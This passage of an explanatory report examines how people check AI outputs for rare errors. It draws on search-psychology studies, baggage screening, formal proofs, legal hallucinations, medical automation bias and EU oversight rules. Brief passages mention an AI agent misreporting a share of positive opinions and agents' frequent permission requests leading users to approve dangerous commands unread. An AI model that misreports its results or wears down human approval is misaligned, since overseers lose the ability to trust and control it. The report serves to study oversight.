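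The firm therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of task, which multiplies the number of audits. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs. Axios reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If physicians reviewed 250 prescriptions in each class and found no errors, that would put each class's error rate below about 1.2%. If they reviewed only 250 patients in total, the same result would support that figure only for the average across all classes, and might provide no evidence about a rarely prescribed drug.

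Firms can also overestimate a system's reliability when they use a few audits to decide which tasks no longer need checking. In Lijo's example, a system is right 80% of the time on every task. A firm audits ten drafts per task and labels a task reliable if at least nine are correct. By luck alone, 38% of the tasks get the label, and their audited drafts are 93% correct. If the firm stopped checking those tasks, one draft in five would still be wrong. It could avoid this mistake by choosing the tasks with one set of audits and measuring their error rates with another.

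## Which ways of checking find rare errors?

A check for rare errors should catch as large a share of errors when they are rare as when they are common. It should also catch well-written errors as reliably as badly written ones, and prevent enough harm to justify the time and money it takes. Rereading takes little effort, but people who reread miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and persuasive errors are the easiest to miss.

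Psychologists have tried many ways to make people search better, mostly without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Peltier and Becker describe seven remedies, only one of which helped people find more rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016) explain that remedy in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Experimenters showed people 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, interrupted by bursts of extra images, 400 in all, half of which contained a weapon. People learned after each extra image whether they had been right. They then missed no more weapons among the ordinary images than among the extra ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

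### Planting errors

In their paper on probe trials, Mark Becker and colleagues at Michigan State University scattered the extra images through the work instead of grouping them. In one experiment, 81 students searched 150 displays for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in a tenth of the displays. In a second block, the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a target, and 80% of these planted targets were the same letter.

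When researchers planted one type of target often, students found 78.9% of the real targets of that type, up from 70.5% without planting. Detection of the other type rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, where all planted targets were of one type, students got no better at finding the other type. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout.

Eye tracking suggests why the benefit was so narrow. Planting letters made students look sooner at similar letters, but it did not make them inspect more letters before giving up. Planting targets of a different kind is no substitute. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* concludes that adding a different, more common kind of target may even make people miss more of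 the rare ones.

If the same holds for text, planting figures from the wrong year in market reports would help analysts find other figures from the wrong year but not invented quotations. A firm would need to plant every kind of error its AI makes, and there may be many. Litvak's test of AI reviewers started from a list of 62 categories of error in psychology papers alone.

As real errors become rarer, each planted error also helps checkers find fewer of them. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 figures, 1% of which are wrong, and adds 1,000 planted errors to raise the apparent error rate to 10%. If detection rises by eight percentage points, about as much as it did for the letters, checkers find eight more of the 100 real errors, or one for every 125 planted. If only 0.1% of the figures are wrong, the firm has to plant 1,100 errors to reach the same rate, and checkers find less than one more real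 error.

Planted errors are more useful for measuring how many errors get through. Suppose checkers catch 30 of 100 planted errors and also find six real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 20 real errors, and about 14 got past the checkers. The six catches alone would not be enough to estimate this. If the planted errors are too easy to find, as Litvak's first set were, the estimate will be too low. Anyone who plants errors in working documents also has to make sure they are all removed before the documents are used.

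The researchers recommend telling people when they miss a planted target, but feedback on ordinary items may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on road hazards in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each scene whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that there was no hazard may teach people not to expect one.

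### Fake weapons at the airport

Airports use *threat image projection* to plant errors for baggage screeners to find every day. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who reports it learns at once that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports also use the results to assess staff. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

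At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the images of loose items in trays as unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to recognise clumsy editing could score well without getting better at finding guns.

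High scores on projected images therefore do not prove that screeners would find real weapons. Peltier and Becker cite a report that baggage screeners missed up to 95% of targets. That report covered other screeners and a different kind of test, so it is unclear how much of the gap between those misses and the high scores comes from unrealistic images. The paper on probe trials mentions research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, but the performance data are classified, so the system is hard for outsiders to evaluate.

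### A second reader

Many hospitals have two radiologists read each mammogram. If their misses were independent, the second reader should find most of what the first missed, but the benefits in practice are less consistent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises studies of breast screening. In some, a second reader found slightly more cancers. Another found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. Laboratory results conflict too. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which the second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed, while *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites one in which pairs missed significantly fewer simulated cancers than people working alone.

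How hard a second reader searches may depend partly on whether they can see what the first reader marked. Cymek had people inspect images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks searched as hard as people working alone. Those who could see the marks searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors. Pairs found more targets than individuals under both arrangements, so a second reader helps somewhat even when they make less effort.

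Cymek also describes a study of document checking, which is closer to reviewing AI outputs. When a highly reliable person had already checked a document, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reader was less reliable. Someone who reviews a report after an accurate AI has checked it may also become less careful. This is a reason to hide the first reader's findings from the second, especially when the first reader is reliable.

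A second reader doubles the work, so Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases would be a better use of the same time. In one arrangement, two students searched each image and a third settled any disagreement. In the other, one student searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted targets. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The students knew about the planted targets and received feedback on them.

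When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, students in the planted condition probably found more of them, but they raised nearly three times as many false alarms, on about 20% of images without a target. They had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from background. There was weak evidence of a real improvement when the targets were letters, which were easier to distinguish. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of students as first searchers in each, and none of the students had medical training.

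Planting errors can lead to more false alarms. It is therefore more promising where checkers can easily find out whether a suspected error is real, as an analyst can by opening a company's accounts, than where they have to rely on their own judgement.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another way to protect a reviewer from a persuasive answer is to show it later. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) asked 20 people without medical training to search 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. A computer marked suspicious areas, but it marked the wrong place on a fifth of the images with cancer and nothing on another fifth.

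People missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the computer's marks immediately and 21% when they searched first and saw the marks afterwards, with no significant change in false alarms. But searching first also made them miss more of the correctly marked cancers (11% rather than 6%), because they sometimes stuck to their first verdict.

In a separate experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks after their own search. They did so only 34% of the time and missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically. So searching first works best if the second look is compulsory.

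Kunar's marks were bright boxes that may have drawn the eye. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced them with a written message beside the image, and people still relied on the computer too much. Participants missed fewer cancers when a definite warning appeared only on suspicious images than when every image carried a verdict. Similarly, readers of a report might stay more alert if checking software flags only the doubtful figures than if it also ticks each figure it accepts.

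*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) used written cases to test the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Trainee teachers read 12 descriptions of classroom problems, and for each one chose a response and a reason for it. They also saw recommendations drafted with GPT-4, half of which Yan had made misleading but plausible. A choice counted as correct if both the response and the reason matched an expert panel's.

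| | Judged first, then saw the AI's advice | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Making a judgement before seeing the advice protected people when the advice was bad and made no significant difference when it was good. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when people assessed the guilt of fictional defendants. Wrong verdicts from a supposed AI reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement.

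Judging first is less certain to help when AI errors are rare. In Yan's experiment, it raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by one point when the advice was right. The one-point drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, judging first improves accuracy only when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. In 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%, it would prevent 16 mistakes and cause 99. If the true drop is zero, judging first helps at any error rate. Only a much larger experiment could show whether the drop is real.

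The extra work is a bigger obstacle. A *blind second answer*, in which somebody does the task without seeing the AI's version, takes as long as the task itself. In OpenAI's test of professional tasks, doing a task took nearly four times as long as a review. Few firms would pay an expert to write every AI report again from scratch, but a blind answer to a single question, such as what a company earned in a particular year, may take only a minute or two.

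### Comparing text with evidence

An analyst can check a revenue figure blind by covering the number in the report, finding the revenue for the stated year in the company's accounts, and writing it down before comparing the two. Neither the quality of the report's prose nor the number of correct figures that came before can affect the result. The analyst is also less likely to misread the accounts in a way that fits the report.

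The evidence for checking sources is strongest when the source gives a definite answer. Lijo's AI reviewer caught every planted error when it looked up every figure, but the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers on law and surgery often couldn't tell whether the pages they found contradicted those answers.

The main weakness of checking sources is that people stop doing it. A firm can test for this by planting figures from the wrong year that look entirely plausible, because anyone who regularly catches them must be opening the accounts. Measuring whether people check is easier than training them to notice errors by eye.

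Software can recalculate totals, percentages and growth rates in seconds. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), a review of opinions about a qualification for software testers, gives the example of an AI agent that reports 70% of opinions as positive when the true share is 47%. Anyone with access to the opinions can recount them. But recalculation does not check the inputs, so it will miss the error if an AI correctly calculates a growth rate from the wrong year's revenue.

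Checkers who cannot look up everything could pick out the items most likely to be wrong, instead of deciding whether each one is wrong. The paper on probe trials describes an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether there was a target. The effect returned in a later experiment, when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An analyst could pick the ten figures in each report that seem most likely to be wrong, even if none looks wrong, and check them all against the accounts instead of judging them by eye. This might keep the effect from returning, but it is untested on text, and it would still miss a wrong figure that looks as ordinary as the rest.

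A random audit is as likely to pick out a persuasive error as a clumsy one. Audits are better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. If an analyst checks 20 of the market report's 400 figures at random, which takes 40 minutes, they have a 5% chance of finding the single wrong one. If the AI had used the wrong year for 40 of the figures, the same audit would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, and the analyst could then look for the others. Auditing outputs that the ordinary checkers have already accepted also shows how many errors those checkers miss.

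### Tests and proofs

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Whether the program passes does not depend on how tidy the code looks or how confidently an AI describes it. Someone has to write the test, but a computer can then run it after every change with almost no effort, and the check is just as thorough after a thousand passes.

A test can find errors only in the cases it tries, so a computer should try many. In the experiments on misleading code, one faulty program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only about a quarter of the full set. If a program gives the wrong result for one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random inputs have a 63% chance of exposing the fault and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Checking so many results requires a way to know the right ones, such as an older program that is slow but trustworthy. If the AI that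 wrote the code also writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

A mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a proof follows by the permitted rules. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture by Naskrecki on translating mathematics into Lean, explains that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts, and unless the kernel has a fault, it will reject every invalid proof, however elegant the proof is and however rarely the AI makes mistakes.

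People do not have to fully understand a proof to verify it with Lean. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own, according to *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, de Moura. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and without fully understanding it.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took too much work for routine use, but AI has changed that. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

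In September, OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the proof into Lean, which OpenAI did in 17 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook, and the comparison is between human working time and machine time. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, people would still have needed nearly 800 times as long.

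Mathematicians have started to require the check before publishing. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that a separate project on the same equations released three results with Lean-checked proofs but held back a fourth because the check had not finished. The blog also notes that such proofs may need maintenance, because definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean may not work in the next.

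The kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. It cannot check whether this is the theorem the mathematician meant to state. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could state the wrong theorem, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of it. Similarly, a company might prove that no unauthorised user can open a file, under a definition of "user" that leaves out people who arrive through a shared link.

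A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on. The reader can still miss a persuasive mistake, but the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and several people can read them separately. The reader should also check that the proof is complete. Vidmar explains in *The AI Architect* that Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a step, which makes Lean assume the step without proof. A search for the word finds these gaps in seconds. Vidmar adds that Lean could not check whether anyone had already published the arguments in OpenAI's ten proofs. Experts have to judge that, and whether a result matters.

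### Which check suits which output

The table gives the cheapest check that comes close to meeting all three tests for each kind of output.

| Kind of output | Cheapest suitable check | What it leaves for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| Figures and quotations from a known source | Look up the original before reading the AI's version, or have software compare them | Whether it is the right source, and a reliable one |
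| Totals, percentages and growth rates | Recalculate them with software | Whether the inputs are right |
| References | Search for each one in a catalogue | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Software with clearly defined behaviour | Run automated tests, including many random inputs | Whether the tests reflect what users need |
| Theorems, and critical properties of software | Check a formal proof by machine | Whether the statement and definitions say what people intended |
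| Short questions that a person can answer unaided | Get a blind second answer where the stakes justify it | Errors that both answers share |
| Large batches of similar, low-stakes outputs | Audit a random sample thoroughly | Isolated errors outside the sample |

No known check meets all three tests for strategic advice, research plans, long arguments in prose, or answers in fields where the reader cannot interpret the sources. The same is true of omissions from summaries and reports. Even the improved automatic checks in the study of medical notes missed most of them. A blind second opinion can help with advice and plans, but it takes as much effort as redoing the work, and two experts may disagree without either being clearly wrong. People can eventually check a forecast against what happened, however persuasive it was, but only after they have acted on it.

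## How much checking happens in practice, and what do rules require?

Most people who use generative AI say they check at least some of its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, using a sample that matched the US population on age, income and other traits. Three of the five researchers work at Google. Of those surveyed, 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

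The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether they check AI results, and if so why and how. They received 890 usable answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Checks at least sometimes | 75% |
| Says they "always" check | 13% |
| Checks rarely or never | 24% |
| Mentions comparing results with other sources | 25% |
| Mentions checking when results look suspicious or contradict what they know | 11% |

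These figures probably overstate how much independent checking happens. People tend to exaggerate good habits, and for some respondents "checking" meant reading the answer for tone or relevance. But the question was open-ended, so some people who compare sources may not have mentioned it.

Some people said they check because they are responsible for the result, or because they don't want to send a client something wrong. Those who don't check mostly said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. A few said they checked less as they came to trust the AI, as the argument for more checking predicts. One of them wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI."

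Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only suspicious results will skip the outputs whose errors are hard to spot. They also found that people disliked general warnings about AI mistakes but welcomed reminders to verify results, and some wanted to know how to verify them. The survey covers only one country in 2025 and does not measure how many errors people caught.

Evidence from particular kinds of work shows more about why errors get through. A person may examine a wrong output and accept it, never examine it, or have too many outputs to examine any of them properly. A better test helps in the first case but does little for someone who has no reason or no time to use it.

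### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, yet lawyers keep citing cases that an AI has made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A short post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), puts the count at 1,545 by 4 June 2026.

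That is an average of about five new entries a day, up from fewer than two a day in 2025. Some may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found, so the true growth may be slower.

The database counts errors that somebody caught. Charlotin says it covers decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, typically fake citations, and does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. It therefore cannot show what share of filings contain invented cases, or what share of invented cases courts miss. The 1,545 catches would mean about 390 misses if courts and opposing lawyers had noticed 80% of the affected filings, and about 6,200 if they had noticed 20%. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) observes that the known cases are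 a tiny part of all litigation, and that the danger comes from the ones courts fail to detect.

Lawyers had a duty to check long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Some courts now make the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Output from specialist products needs checking too. The same article cites a 2025 paper by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools which retrieve real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

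Penalties vary widely:

- In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, as Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.
- In September New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).
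- That month a federal judge also barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- In October a New York judge who had already ended a case over false citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

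Such penalties deter less as errors become rarer. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and a lawyer needs two minutes to look up each one, so a full check takes an hour, worth $300. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those, skipping the check costs an average of $75 when the penalty is $3,000 and $975 when it is $39,000. If a better AI cuts the share of affected briefs to 1%, even the larger penalty averages only $195, which is less than the check costs. A lawyer who considered only the fine would then stop checking. Lawyers also risk damage to their reputation and the loss of their licence, but these too become less likely as errors become rarer. The client might still want the full check, because an invented case could lose them the lawsuit.

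The evidence from law suggests that AI errors get through mainly because lawyers skip checks. An invented case may look convincing, but a search for it will normally fail, so a lawyer who had searched would probably have caught it. Lack of time also plays a part. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

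Skipping the check also shifts the work to other people. Judges have complained that invented citations distract them from the merits of cases, and opposing lawyers have to investigate authorities that don't exist. The New York order put part of that burden back on the person who had skipped the check.

### Nurses and doctors given wrong advice

In health care, the best experiments show people accepting an AI's error even after looking at the case themselves. Researchers at Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review ten historical intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10 after seeing an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the patient's vital signs, both, or neither.

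*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants separated emergencies from other cases with and without AI predictions. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% means that participants rated emergencies lower than other cases. For example, if nurses rated emergencies three points higher than other cases without AI, a fall of 120% would leave them rating emergencies 0.6 points lower. Some of the cases that misled the AI were easy for participants working without it. Adding notes on the vital signs to the predictions did not significantly change the results.

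The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants missed errors because they could not reliably tell when a prediction was right, not because they were too lazy to check. Most participants were students, however, and Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* notes that their clinical training varied. Experienced nurses on a ward, who can examine the patient, might do better.

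The AI would still improve average performance if misleading predictions were uncommon. Suppose every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The average would improve as long as fewer than about 36% of the predictions were misleading. With 1% misleading, it would improve by about 58%. The researchers object to judging a system by its average because a large average gain can hide a few severe failures. They want hospitals to test people and AI together, with separate results for cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly.

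*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 qualified doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources as they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

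| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The averages in the table include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right roughly 62% of the time in the other three cases, so they rejected many of the errors but far from all.

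Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Part of the gap in scores may come from help that the second group never received, rather than from harm done by flawed advice. We also can't tell from the scores how many doctors looked for other evidence and misread it, and how many accepted ChatGPT's advice without checking.

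Errors were also common in this trial. A doctor who notices a mistake has good reason to distrust the next recommendation, but rarely gets that warning if the AI is wrong once in a hundred cases. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that a course will be enough against rare errors, though it doesn't prove that training fails against them.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

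The clearest measurements from software are about review capacity. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes. But the average change was 154% larger, changes spent 91% longer in review, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

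Review time rose by a smaller percentage than the size of the changes. If reviewers had spent all of that time reading, they would have spent about a quarter less time on each line. Some of it was probably waiting, so they probably read each line for even less time.

Together, 9% more bugs and 21% more tasks imply about 10% fewer bugs per task, so the rise in bugs does not mean that the work got worse. But more defects reached the people who used the software. The 10% is only a rough estimate, because Faros may have drawn the two figures from somewhat different comparisons. The figures are correlations, and heavy users of AI may have differed from other teams in ways that affect bugs. The data also cover only reported bugs.

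Developers who supervise AI agents also take shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve, but each approval is still recorded as if someone had checked. This fatigue helps explain why most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

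Software therefore has all three problems, and limited review capacity makes the other two worse. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read can let them wait, skim them or approve them unread.

### Research that is easier to write than to review

On 1 October 2026, the scientific preprint server arXiv responded to the same pressure by capping each submitter at two papers a month. Its paper *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

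Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October. A cap per person limits only the most prolific submitters, so it can't prevent more people from each sending one or two papers. It also doesn't help moderators recognise false claims. Zhao and colleagues estimate that moderators miss most invented references, which suggests that lack of time is not the only problem.

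The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, added a test of understanding. Under experimental rules for 2027, every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers each, and submissions are public and carry their names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the programme committee, says the committee introduced the rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

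The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. With the same total reviewing time, each paper would get less than half as much as before. Requiring a video discourages careless submissions because it takes some effort to make, and making submissions public puts authors' reputations at risk. Both rules give authors a stronger reason to check their work before it reaches a reviewer. A video cannot show that a proof is correct, though, since an author who understands a flawed proof can explain it well.

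Reviewers may also lack the evidence to check a result, however much time they have. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process by themselves, mostly in computing and AI. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a particular run. Seeds matter because the same program can give a different result each time it runs. Only 38% of the systems had a reported method for checking whether a finding was new.

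Older research robots set a better example. Ding and colleagues note that a robot scientist studying yeast genes two decades ago logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form, so that others could trace each claim. Developers who publish such records make every later check quicker, whereas a cap on submissions only reduces the number of checks needed. The survey covered only 24 systems, and its two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

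### Teachers who let harsh grades stand

Organisations often reassure people that a human will check an AI's decisions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this kind of checking with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list that marked every answer right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair grade was 2.

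Half the teachers learned that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was therefore three points off.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
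| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of an unduly harsh grade uncorrected when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The unadjusted difference was 0.2 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' background and location, it was 0.3 points, or 22%, the figure they emphasise. For lenient grades, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

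Megalokonomou suggested in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as a sign of competence. The survey offers some support, since teachers who rated the grader's ability more highly tended to correct it less. But they gave those ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying those choices. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

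Teachers also failed to fully correct harsh grades that they thought a colleague had proposed. In the table, their own grades still differed from the fair grade by an average of nearly half of the original three-point error, even though they had a list of right and wrong answers and needed only to count. They did somewhat worse when the grade was labelled as AI-proposed. Some teachers may have had other reasons for their grades, such as generosity towards a weak student, which could explain why lenient grades ended up further from the fair one.

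Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that real grading is more ambiguous and more tiring than grading in their study, and that either difference could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment. The study shows that people can let an error through when the evidence against it is on the page. But each teacher saw only one grade, so the study did not test how people respond to a long run of correct grades.

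### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan and AI that evaluates students, so the requirement would cover a grading system like the one in the Greek experiment. Most everyday uses, such as drafting a market report, would fall outside the requirement.

Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

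- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

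These duties have not yet started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 rightly addresses automation bias but sets no standard for how well overseers must perform. A supplier could give staff a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether they catch 10% of errors or 90%. The doctors in Pakistan knew more about the weaknesses of AI than most users, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes overseers' judgement.

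EU rules already hold airport baggage screeners to a minimum detection rate. A regulator could set a similar minimum for people who check AI outputs, using planted errors to test them. This would be practical for grades or loan decisions, where an expert can establish the right answer, but much harder for judgements on which experts disagree.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies how governments use technology, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that duties like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some told officials they could override an algorithm, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

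1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research shows that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect, because they cannot reliably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its errors.
3. Oversight therefore provides little protection, but its presence makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt.
4. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the official who approved the decision, and the people who built or bought the system escape it.

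Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. Without such evidence, the agency would not be able to cite human checking as a reason to use the algorithm.

Green's argument depends on its second step, which holds better in some kinds of work than in others. The examples of the nurses and the Greek teachers support it. The example of the lawyers doesn't, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for a case by name, so lawyers can meet a duty to look up citations. Green was also writing about algorithms that score people, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, where an official has no answer to look up.

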